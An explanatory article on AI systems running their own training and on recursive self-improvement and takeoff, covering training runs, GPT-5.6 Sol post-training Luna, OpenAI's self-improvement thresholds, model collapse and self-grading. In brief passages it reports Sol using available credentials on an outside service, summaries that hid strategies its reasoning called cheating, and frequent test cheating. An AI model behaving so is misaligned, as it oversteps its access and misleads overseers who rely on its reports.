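# AI Systems That Run Their Own Training: What It Takes and What It Means for Takeoff

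## What it means for an AI system to run its own training

An AI system runs its own training when it prepares the data for an AI model, starts the training job on a cluster of computers, watches the job and judges the result, all of which people used to do by hand. The model being trained may be a copy of the system, a smaller model or the system's successor. AI companies now give AI a growing share of this work. If each model helps build a better one, which is then better at building the next, progress could become self-reinforcing, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and most arguments about it concern its speed. That speed depends partly on ideas, but also on chips, money and the weeks or months that a large training run takes.

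### Weights, checkpoints and agents

Suppose a person asks a model to make itself better at counting problems, such as finding how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit side by side. (The answer is 3,600, if rotations of the same seating count once.) These problems are a convenient example because a short program can list every seating and check an answer without human help.

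The model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers inside that calculation are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Any skill the model has at seating problems, including the rule for round tables, is spread across the weights rather than stored in a single one. During training, a program compares the model's output with a target, works out which small change to each weight would have brought the two closer, makes those changes and moves on to the next example.

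Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing power. The model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and the result is called a base model. Given the seating problem, a base model may write a solution or, just as readily, another exam question, since its training text contains both. Post-training is everything that turns the base model into a useful assistant, including practice on tasks with a reward for success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, although more computing power for pretraining still helps. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand worked seating problems. During any of these stages, the training program saves checkpoints, which are files containing all the model's weights at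 that moment.

A model on its own only returns text, so it has to be part of an agent to start a training job. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that observes, acts through tools and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is everything around the model that makes this possible: the standing instructions, the tools, the memory files and the code that ties them together. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent as *A* = (*M*, *H*; *E*), where *M* is the model, *H* is the harness and *E* is the environment the agent works in. An agent can therefore get better at seating problems through a change in *M* or *H*, but only a change in *M* involves training.

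### Four outcomes of one request

The person's request could end in four quite different ways, and people use the phrase "self-improving AI" for all of them.

An AI system can improve itself with the fewest resources by leaving its weights alone and changing its harness, the instructions and code around the model. For example, an agent that solves seating problems might write itself a note to count all the seatings first and then subtract the forbidden ones, and add a small program that checks the total. It can then score higher with the same network. The Gödel Agent, one of the systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues, works this way and can rewrite its own running code. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of its self-modifications and tests them against coding benchmarks. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that people who build software agents now use "recursive self-improvement"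 for loops in which the model's weights never change. Changing the harness does not always help. Chen and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a test of written procedures for agents, procedures written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

Alternatively, the agent can fine-tune a copy of itself. In STaR, a standard recipe, the model attempts many problems with its reasoning written out, is fine-tuned on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and then repeats the process. With 2,000 counting problems and eight attempts at each, the agent would have 16,000 solutions, of which perhaps 6,000 would be correct and become training data. The skill is then stored in the copy's weights, so the copy doesn't need a note.

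Or the agent can train another model, perhaps a small network that only solves counting problems and costs little to run. This does not change the agent's own abilities. *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a related exercise that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs at every release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, separate from Claude, and has to make that code run as fast as possible.

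Finally, the agent could produce its successor, a model that replaces it and may also take over training. Nobody would build a successor just for counting problems, because it would have to match the old model at everything else too. For a frontier model, that requires a full training pipeline, with all its data, hardware and tests. In July, Schlak (2026) wrote in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI could already optimise small parts of its own software.

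### Why a finished job changes nothing by itself

Suppose the agent runs on checkpoint A. The computers that serve it have loaded A's weights into memory and use them to generate every word it writes. A separate training job adjusts a copy of A and saves the result as checkpoint B. The agent still runs on A, so its own skill at seating problems has not changed. It can test B on 200 new problems and find that B gets more of them right, but it learns this only from the test results, as it would with any other model.

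B takes over only when a person or program points the serving computers at the new file. An agent could make the switch itself if it had the right credentials. Otherwise, the better model would stay unused on a disk. After the switch, B may read A's notes and continue A's unfinished work, so users see one continuous assistant even though A's weights did not change.

Test-time training combines training and deployment into one step. The system updates its weights while it is in use, for a single question or session, and the training program writes the changes directly into the working copy. Chen and colleagues found 87 papers on the subject in a supplementary search. For the large training jobs that produce a new general-purpose model, training and deployment remain separate steps, and the gap between them is a natural place for a human check.

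### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might improve machines without limit is much older than the machinery just described. Good (1962), by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton". People would teach it how it was built, then ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the widely quoted version and defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent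 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in an excerpt on Bookmate).

The philosopher David Chalmers explained why machines that design better than people can would lead to an "explosion". If human beings design a machine that is better at design than they are, it can design something better than the best machine human beings could make. Since human beings made this machine, it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the machines it designs. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) turns this argument into three premises: there will be AI of at least average human intelligence; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond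 a mouse. Chalmers took "soon" to mean within decades, though he allowed that years would not be an unreasonable guess.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using a capacity it has: a disaster, a lack of motivation, or people who actively prevent it. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that resource limits are hard to classify. A shortage of chips might count as a defeater, or it might mean that the machine never had the capacity to build a successor. When Good wrote, design looked like an almost purely intellectual activity. But a present-day neural network has to be trained, so even a brilliant design can't become a working system without enough computing power.

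The argument also leaves open how large each improvement will be, and an explosion requires improvements that don't shrink too quickly. If the first machine builds one that is 10 percent better, the next achieves a 5 percent gain, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, then every machine is better than the one before, but capability levels off about 21 percent above where it began.

Chalmers distinguishes Good's argument from a second one, the "speed explosion", which goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years, though Chalmers notes that physical limits would prevent this. The total is finite only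 because every part of the cycle shrinks. If each generation also needs three months of training, however fast its designers think, there can be at most four generations a year.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Anthropic defines the term strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It says "we are not there yet" and does not regard the outcome as inevitable. It describes a progression from people writing all the code, to chatbots that supply snippets, to agents that edit whole files, to the agents of 2026, which run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", is marked with a question mark instead of a date. According to Anthropic, people were still better at choosing important problems, spotting unreliable results and knowing when to give up on an approach.

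Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines the same term as an AI system creating a better one, "which in turn designs and creates an even better one", and so on. This definition requires the chain of improvement to continue, but it does not require people to be absent. A system could meet Anthropic's definition by building one successor with no human help, even if that successor were no better at building the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) moves further from Anthropic's definition by treating Good's idea as a feedback process in technology, which could run through a mixed group of AI agents, human researchers and automated tests without any program rewriting itself. For takeoff, whether the chain continues matters more than whether AI runs it alone. A laboratory where people make a handful of decisions a week and AI does the rest could speed up a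 great deal without meeting Anthropic's definition.

What has to improve along the chain is the ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this condition to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who separated a growing capacity to improve from better performance at a task. Liu and colleagues put it in a formula:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

Here *X* is whatever is changing, *Φ* is the feedback, and *I* is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and keeps some. In the counting example, *X* is the model's weights, *Φ* is the record of right and wrong answers, and *I* is the agent with its fine-tuning script. Ten rounds with the same agent and script may make *X* much better at seating arrangements but leave *I* unchanged. The loop becomes recursive when the new model is used as the agent and is better than the old one at diagnosing failures, choosing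 data or writing the script. Skill at counting problems is weak evidence that the model is better at any of these tasks.

### Where the four outcomes sit

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in use (393 papers), its weights through a training phase (340), the evaluator that decides what counts as better (318), or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how much people are involved. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change, for instance every batch of seating problems before training. With a human *on* the loop, a program marks the answers, and a person audits the outcome and decides whether to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review.

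| What the agent does | What the survey would call it | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its prompts and tools | Deployment-time self-evolution | Usually on the loop, with a fixed benchmark as the test |
| Fine-tunes a copy of itself | Training-time self-iteration | Usually on the loop, with automatic marking |
| Trains a smaller or different model | Auto research | Usually on the loop; a few closed-loop experiments |
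| Produces the successor that replaces it | Auto research | Closed loop only if no person reviews the result; not yet achieved |

The last two rows differ in whether the new model takes over the old one's job. That difference is the one that matters for takeoff, but neither axis records it, so the rows share a category. The evaluator has no row of its own because an agent might tamper with it in any of the four. If the agent is allowed to rewrite the program that checks the seating answers, a rising score no longer shows that anything has improved at mathematics. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish between bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed outside test, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test or the process by which it improves.

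Nearly all the work Chen and colleagues found is bounded and has a human on the loop. One of the experiments that came closest to falling outside this group, A-Evolve-Training, ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with nobody in the loop, though people had fixed the objective and the range of what it could try. One person classified the work, and the count covers only published research. Chen and colleagues concede that they can see industrial practice only as far as laboratories publish it.

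In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, some at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), they ask whether self-improvement could ease the rising cost of developing advanced models. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) lists the roadmap's five levels. At Level 1, the AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weak spots, such as failing on round tables in particular, and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it decides what to learn next and how to adapt after deployment. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process. The researchers classified 491 papers, placing 75.4 percent at the first two levels and 5.9 percent at the fifth.

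These levels measure control over the process of improvement, regardless of whether any weights change. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* claims the first three levels for a system that improves only the material around its model. The Rundown AI notes that even at Level 5, the highest level, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant or refuse computing resources and veto a release.

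## How a model launches and supervises a training run

The agent in the counting example has 6,000 correct solutions on disk and a checkpoint, A, to fine-tune on them. Producing a better checkpoint takes nine steps, and the agent performs most of them by typing commands, much as a human engineer would. The tool that starts the training can be a single command that takes the name of a settings file and the number of processors to use, and returns a job number. The training itself happens on other machines, which run the same program whether a person or a model submitted it.

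### One run from goal to hand-over

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Permission the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal and starting checkpoint | A request and a list of saved models | A target score and one checkpoint | To read that checkpoint |
| Prepare the data | Problems, attempted solutions, an answer checker | A training set and separate test sets | To use the data for training |
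| Write the configuration | An older settings file, the data, the checkpoint | A new settings file | To edit settings or training code |
| Obtain processors | An estimate of memory and hours | A reservation on a cluster | A quota or a budget |
| Start the job | The settings file and the reservation | A running job | To submit jobs from an account |
| Watch the job | Logs and error messages | A finished run, or a restart | To read logs and to stop and restart jobs |
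| Evaluate the checkpoints | Saved checkpoints and test problems | Scores | To run the tests, but not to edit them |
| Select one | Scores | One checkpoint and the reasons for it | Sometimes a person's signature |
| Hand it over | The checkpoint and a record of the run | A model that the serving computers can load | To write to the deployment system |

A request to "get better at counting problems" is too vague for a program to check, so the agent first has to turn it into a measurable target, such as solving 55 percent of 200 unseen problems (A solves 37.5 percent) while losing no more than a point on a general coding test. Without the coding test, the run can hit its target and still produce a worse assistant. The agent also has to choose a starting checkpoint. If it starts from the base model, it loses all of A's post-training. It also needs access to the checkpoint file, which companies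 may restrict. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and controls access to them, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Mistakes in the data rarely stop a job, which makes them hard to notice. Easy problems yield up to eight correct solutions each and the hardest yield none, so most of the 6,000 solutions show things that A could already do. The agent can even this out by keeping only two or three solutions per problem. It also has to look for reworded test problems in the training set. If a test problem about eight guests at a round table appears there with eight delegates instead, the model can recall the answer, and the test no longer measures skill. The limits on which data the agent may use are often legal. For example, customers' conversations may be stored on the same disk but be off limits for training.

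The configuration is a text file with perhaps a few dozen settings, of which the learning rate is usually the most delicate. At each step, the training program calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the target text. It then changes every weight *w* by a rule that, in its simplest form, is

*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

where *g* is the gradient, meaning how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is too small, the new checkpoint is almost identical to A. If it is too large, every step overshoots, and the model can lose the ability to write a coherent sentence. The agent also picks the batch size, which is the number of examples per step. With a batch of 64, one pass through the 6,000 solutions takes 94 steps and two passes take 188, so saving every 47 steps gives four checkpoints to choose from. Few engineers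 write such a file from nothing. They copy one from a run that worked and change what needs changing, and an agent with access to old runs can do the same. The worst errors here are quiet ones, such as a formatting mistake that trains the model to write questions instead of answers.

Next the agent has to work out how many processors it needs, which usually depends on memory. A common training method stores each weight along with its gradient and some running averages, which takes about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, plus memory for processing the training examples, while an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, has 80. The agent can spread the model over several processors or train an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction is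 the product of two thin blocks, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, so the agent trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 percent as many. If the agent underestimates memory, the job crashes within minutes, and if it overestimates, it may wait in a queue for days or pay for idle processors.

An agent can start a training job with one command, though a sensible agent runs ten training steps first to catch errors such as a mistyped file name. Permission to run that command is more serious than it looks, because a training job is a program and can do anything that the account running it can do. Models don't always use such access as people intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service, using credentials that were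 available to it, and triggered a security alert.

Once the job is running, hardware failures are routine. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. After a failure, the agent restarts from the last checkpoint, which in the counting example loses at most 47 steps. An unstable loss needs more judgement. The loss should fall quickly at first and then slowly, with some jitter. A sudden spike may disappear by itself, or it may grow until the numbers overflow and the model is ruined. The agent can go back to a checkpoint from before the spike, lower the learning rate or skip the batch that caused it. A loss that falls almost to zero is also a bad sign, because it suggests the model is memorising the 6,000 solutions. A small script can check the numbers each minute and alert the agent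 when one leaves its normal range, so the agent doesn't have to read every line of the log.

Suppose the four checkpoints solve 96, 109, 113 and 111 of the 200 test problems. The third checkpoint's two-problem lead over the fourth is too small to show that it is better, because chance alone typically moves scores like these by about seven problems in either direction. The top score also tends to be slightly too high, because the agent picked that checkpoint partly for its luck on those 200 problems. A careful agent therefore keeps another test set and uses it once, after choosing.

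People also need to see the scores as well as the agent's account of them. The UK institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. OpenAI reports that Sol's summaries for the user often played down or left out strategies that Sol had described in its reasoning as cheating.

The hand-over should include the data, settings and code version, so that somebody else can repeat the run. The usual failures are handing over the wrong file, or a compressed version of the model that behaves differently from the one the agent tested. The new model may also have to wait for approval. According to OpenAI, Astra had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

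### Internal clusters, hosted services and rented machines

Inside an AI company, the agent trains models through the company's own job system. It gets a terminal, a copy of the code and an account with the scheduler, the program that assigns processors to waiting jobs. The agent may be able to change anything from the data to the training algorithm, and it can use the records of old runs as worked examples. If its account allows, it can also access the company's best weights.

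A hosted fine-tuning service handles most of this work. The customer uploads a file of examples, picks a model and adjusts a few settings. The provider finds the processors, deals with crashes and gives the customer the name of a new model to send questions to. Often the provider only has to store an adapter for each customer and can share one copy of the original model among all of them. An agent can order such a job with a few web requests and an account that has credit. But it is limited to what the service offers, and the provider can reject the data or withdraw the model. Some services give finer control by letting the customer's program send each batch and decide when to update the weights, while the provider's machines do the arithmetic.

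An agent can train open weights on rented hardware by downloading a published model, renting processors from a cloud company and running free training software. Nobody has to approve the data or the result, but the agent needs money, an account and a licence that allows the use, and it has to handle every failure itself. A 2023 survey asked almost 3,000 AI researchers when AI would be able to do this, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports their forecast as "as soon as 2028". By July 2026 OpenAI was using much the same task as a routine test, PostTrainBench Lite, which gives the agent a small open base model, one H100, internet access and five hours. The agent has to choose the data, training method and settings, and decide what to do with intermediate results.

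None of these routes lets an outsider fine-tune a closed model without the company's help, because the weights stay on the company's computers and customers exchange text with the model. To calculate *g* in the update rule, the training program has to run the example forwards through the network and then work backwards through all its weights. It then has to write the change to the weights file. A customer can't do either step, and couldn't install even a correctly guessed change, because the serving computers load the company's copy of the weights.

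The same goes for an agent that runs on the closed model. It can open the file containing its own weights only if somebody has given its account access. With a customer's account, it can train an open model or order a fine-tuned version of the closed one from the provider, if the provider sells one. It might be able to fine-tune a full copy of itself if it has an account inside the company.

Outsiders have a partial substitute in distillation, which means collecting a closed model's answers and training a different model to imitate them. The closed model doesn't change, but the imitator can gain enough skill that OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats distillation as a safety problem and describes layers of defence against it.

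### How GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna

The best-known case of a model running a real company's training job dates from July 2026, when OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models and announced that Sol, the flagship, had autonomously post-trained Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that after Luna's pretraining, a researcher gave Sol what OpenAI called a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, the company's platform for coding agents. In the prompt, which OpenAI showed with parts blacked out, the researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, pick suitable processors, launch the training script and verify that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that "the automated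 researcher is pretty close".

Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, soon clarified that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it for Sol's own post-training. Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job, not to invent a training recipe. Liu still thought this was "a huge deal" and estimated that it would otherwise have "taken two staff researchers maybe an extra two weeks".

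Of the nine steps, the prompt covered the configuration, the processors, the launch and the monitoring. People had already decided to make Luna and supplied its pretrained checkpoint, and most of the difficult choices in the configuration came from an earlier run. The remaining work still took skill, because a smaller model fits on fewer processors and often needs a different learning rate. It may also fail the hardest practice tasks so consistently that it never earns a reward and learns nothing from them, in which case somebody has to find easier ones.

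Liu's figure of four person-weeks is one employee's estimate, with no timed comparison behind it, but it is plausible for a job of this kind. It covers only labour, and Luna's training still had to run on the processors, whoever wrote the settings file. The job also did not start a chain of improvement, because Luna is a weaker model than Sol and a worse candidate for running the next job.

OpenAI had made a related claim in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex and called it the company's first model to be instrumental in creating itself. Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Engineers were using one checkpoint as an assistant on many separate tasks while they trained later ones. The Luna case sounds less like self-improvement because Sol worked on a different model, but Sol took a run from settings file to finished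 launch on one short instruction. By September, OpenAI was describing a level of involvement between these two for its new flagship. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index and its High threshold

OpenAI also tried to put a number on this kind of ability. Its RSI Index (for recursive self-improvement) combines several tests based on AI research work, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists these results:

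| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in real OpenAI experiments | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing kernels, the low-level programs that do a chip's arithmetic | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| Speeding up the pretraining of a small model | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| Post-training small open models | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

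Sol's 16.2-point lead over GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, became the headline figure. The lead is hard to interpret because the index is not a plain average of the four tests, which would give Sol about 47, and a point does not correspond to a fixed number of weeks of work. Luna scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the index despite doing worse on three of the four tests.

The separate scores are easier to interpret. The pretraining test measures the share of training time an agent cuts while still reaching a set level of quality. Sol cut about a tenth, while the best human solution cuts 72 percent. Sol also scored slightly below the cheaper Terra on both tests that involve training a language model. Sol's largest gain over GPT-5.5 was in kernels, where a program can check each attempt for correctness and speed.

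On the same day, OpenAI judged that none of the three models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The threshold comes from the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities OpenAI tracks. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

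Saving two researchers two weeks on the Luna job was not enough to meet the threshold, which concerns help across the whole range of research. That job was one task with a proven recipe to follow, and Sol did much less well when it had to come up with the recipe. In the post-training test, OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design and carry out a full recipe across different base models and goals. The company also warned that success on the small pretraining test did not demonstrate an ability to design and operate a frontier-scale run. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this judgement on other results and on incidents OpenAI had shared, because Sol had cheated so often on METR's own software tasks that METR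 did not regard the measurement as robust.

The debugging test consists of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Sol's score is equivalent to solving 28 of them. In September, Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to solving 32, which OpenAI said was still below its indicative threshold for High. On November 17 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). So four months after the Luna job, OpenAI had a model that, by its own standard, was as useful to each member of its research staff as a good research engineer.

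The only level above High is Critical, which a model reaches if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay written before the GPT-5.6 release, objects that this would allow about three years of effective progress before the threshold was met. It also objects that OpenAI certifies itself and never defines "generational improvement" in measurable terms. METR's review of Sol partly addresses the self-certification objection. The timing objection seems right, because a test that requires months of very fast progress is a poor way to decide whether to allow that progress.

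As a remedy, the essay proposes that developers halt when a model's time horizon on METR's tests passes two months, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. But METR could not rely on this measurement for Sol.

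## What a model can learn from its own output

The agent in the counting example fine-tunes a copy of its own model on solutions that the same model wrote. The solutions include nothing from a better mathematician, so the copy's improvement comes from whatever selects which ones to keep. A model that trains on everything it writes gains nothing, and over many rounds it can lose some of its ability.

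### Imitation and model collapse

Take the seating problem with eight people, two of whom refuse to sit side by side. Suppose the model gives the right answer, 3,600, on 20 percent of its tries. On the other 80 percent it forgets that the table is round and answers 30,240, which is correct for a straight row. Call this distribution of answers *Q*. A successor with distribution *R* now trains on an unlimited supply of these answers, right and wrong alike. Its average loss is the cross-entropy:

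E[−log *R*(*X*)] = *H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

Here *X* is an answer drawn from the old model. The entropy *H*(*Q*) measures how varied the old model's answers are and does not depend on the successor. The divergence *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far the successor's distribution *R* is from the old model's distribution *Q*. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest at *R* = *Q*. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) concludes that pure self-imitation has no direction of improvement.

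If the successor answers 3,600 with probability *r*, its loss in bits is −0.2 log₂ *r* − 0.8 log₂(1 − *r*). That comes to 0.72 at *r* = 0.2, 1.00 at *r* = 0.5 and 2.69 at *r* = 0.9. So if a successor were right 90% of the time, this training would push it back towards being right 20% of the time.

Real training uses a finite sample, so a model can also lose rare methods by chance. Suppose 1 percent of the model's solutions use an unusual method, and the next model trains on 100 solutions. The chance that none of them uses the method is 37 percent. If the next model copies that sample exactly, the method is lost permanently, because no later sample can contain it. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as the chance that two random answers differ, and show that each round of copying from *N* samples removes, on average, 1/*N* of the remaining variety. With 100 samples a round, about 63 percent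 of the variety is gone after 100 rounds.

Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse. The best-known demonstration is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases and degenerate. The formula covers only exact copying, and real neural networks behave in more complicated ways. Developers also rarely discard all their old data, and keeping it can prevent collapse.

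Some outside data in each round also helps. If 1 percent of every training set comes from the real distribution and the sample is very large, the model's distance from that distribution halves about every 69 rounds. The 2026 paper corrects Zenil's earlier argument that collapse follows if the outside share shrinks towards zero. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on close the gap completely, because their sum grows without limit, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how little outside information is enough for real language models.

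### What a checker adds

If the model tries each of 1,000 seating problems eight times and has a 20 percent chance of solving the problem on each try, it writes 8,000 solutions, and about 1,600 are right. The checking program deletes the other 6,400. The chance of failing a problem eight times in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so about 832 of the problems keep at least one correct solution.

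Training on the 1,600 remaining solutions is still imitation, but the model now imitates *Q* with the wrong answers removed. For the problem with eight people, this puts all the probability on 3,600, so the loss is now lowest at *r* = 1. Fine-tuning won't reach *r* = 1, and the important measure is the model's success rate on problems it has not seen. Suppose that rate rises to 35 percent. In the next round, eight tries at each of 1,000 new problems would yield about 2,800 correct solutions, covering 968 of the problems. The model wrote all of its training data, and the checker marked 8,000 attempts right or wrong.

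A model learns mostly from problems it solves some of the time, so this method can fail even when the average success rate is 20 percent. If the model always solves 200 of the problems and never solves the other 800, the program still keeps 1,600 solutions, but they all show things the model already does.

The checker also has to be more accurate as the problems get harder. If a model solves 20 percent of problems, 8,000 tries produce 1,600 correct solutions and 6,400 wrong ones. A checker that accepts all the correct solutions and 5 percent of the wrong ones lets in 320 wrong solutions, so a sixth of the training set is wrong. If the model solves only 2 percent, the same checker lets in 392 wrong solutions and only 160 correct ones. A checker that looks only at final answers also accepts lucky guesses, and random guessing on a test with five options is right 20 percent of the time.

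A program with the right answers is only one way to give a model information that its own output lacks. In a game, the rules determine who won, and timing a rewritten program shows whether it runs faster. People can choose the better of two answers, which gives the model information about their wishes that it could not work out alone. Facts that neither the model nor the checker contains, such as the result of last week's experiment, can come only from new data.

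Distillation can also improve a model without adding any facts. In the example, the model already solves 83 percent of the problems with eight tries and a checker, but this takes eight times the compute of one try. Training raises its single-try success rate part of the way to 83 percent. Similarly, a model may answer well after pages of reasoning and badly when it has to answer at once. Training it to give its reasoned answers right away lets it answer well with less compute, and the next round of search then starts from a better model.

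### STaR and the problems a model never solves

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced STaR, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning. They tried it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They gave the model ten worked examples to start from and ran further rounds until the score stopped rising. To avoid overfitting, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J.

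The final model scored 72.5 percent, which was 12.5 points better than GPT-J trained directly on the answers and about the same as a model 30 times larger. On sums of up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds. GPT-J had started below 1 percent on two-digit sums.

The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and deleting the hint before training. This adds harder problems to the training set, but a model that has seen the answer can write reasoning that would never have led it there without the hint.

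Even a sound checker doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Lin in which models practised writing code against a genuine pass-or-fail test. Their success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

### Models that grade themselves

Most tasks have no answer key, so researchers have tried using the model's own judgement instead. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one model writes several answers to a request, grades them, and trains to prefer the ones with higher grades. The new model writes and grades the answers in the next round, so the grading might improve along with the answers.

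Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a model's grades of its own answers reflect their correctness. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged its answers without an answer key, and trained to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 percent of the answers, up from 72 percent, but the share that was correct, measured against a key the model never saw, stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores did not inflate.

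The gap was so large partly because Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so it can overstate it less when the model gives few of them. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 76 to 88 percent and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points. But to extend a model's abilities, a developer has to train it on problems it usually gets wrong, which is where self-grading did worst.

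A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, even though all of them had to agree. Zhou cut false acceptances from 72 percent to about 1 percent by making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the method depends on how many of the problems the judge can solve.

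An easier method skips grading and rewards the answer that the model gives most often or most confidently. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that all rewards of this kind make the model more likely to give the answers it already favours. In the seating example, the most common answer is 30,240, so training would drive the 20 percent towards zero. A model that started at 60 percent would move towards 100. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method they tried, and when it fell depended more on which answers the model favoured at the start than on the engineering. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

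Sharpening does let a model gain from its own output without a checker. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a model got better at writing code by training on its own samples, drawn with a method that excluded unlikely words. This is consistent with the result about imitation, because the trimmed samples no longer follow the distribution *Q*.

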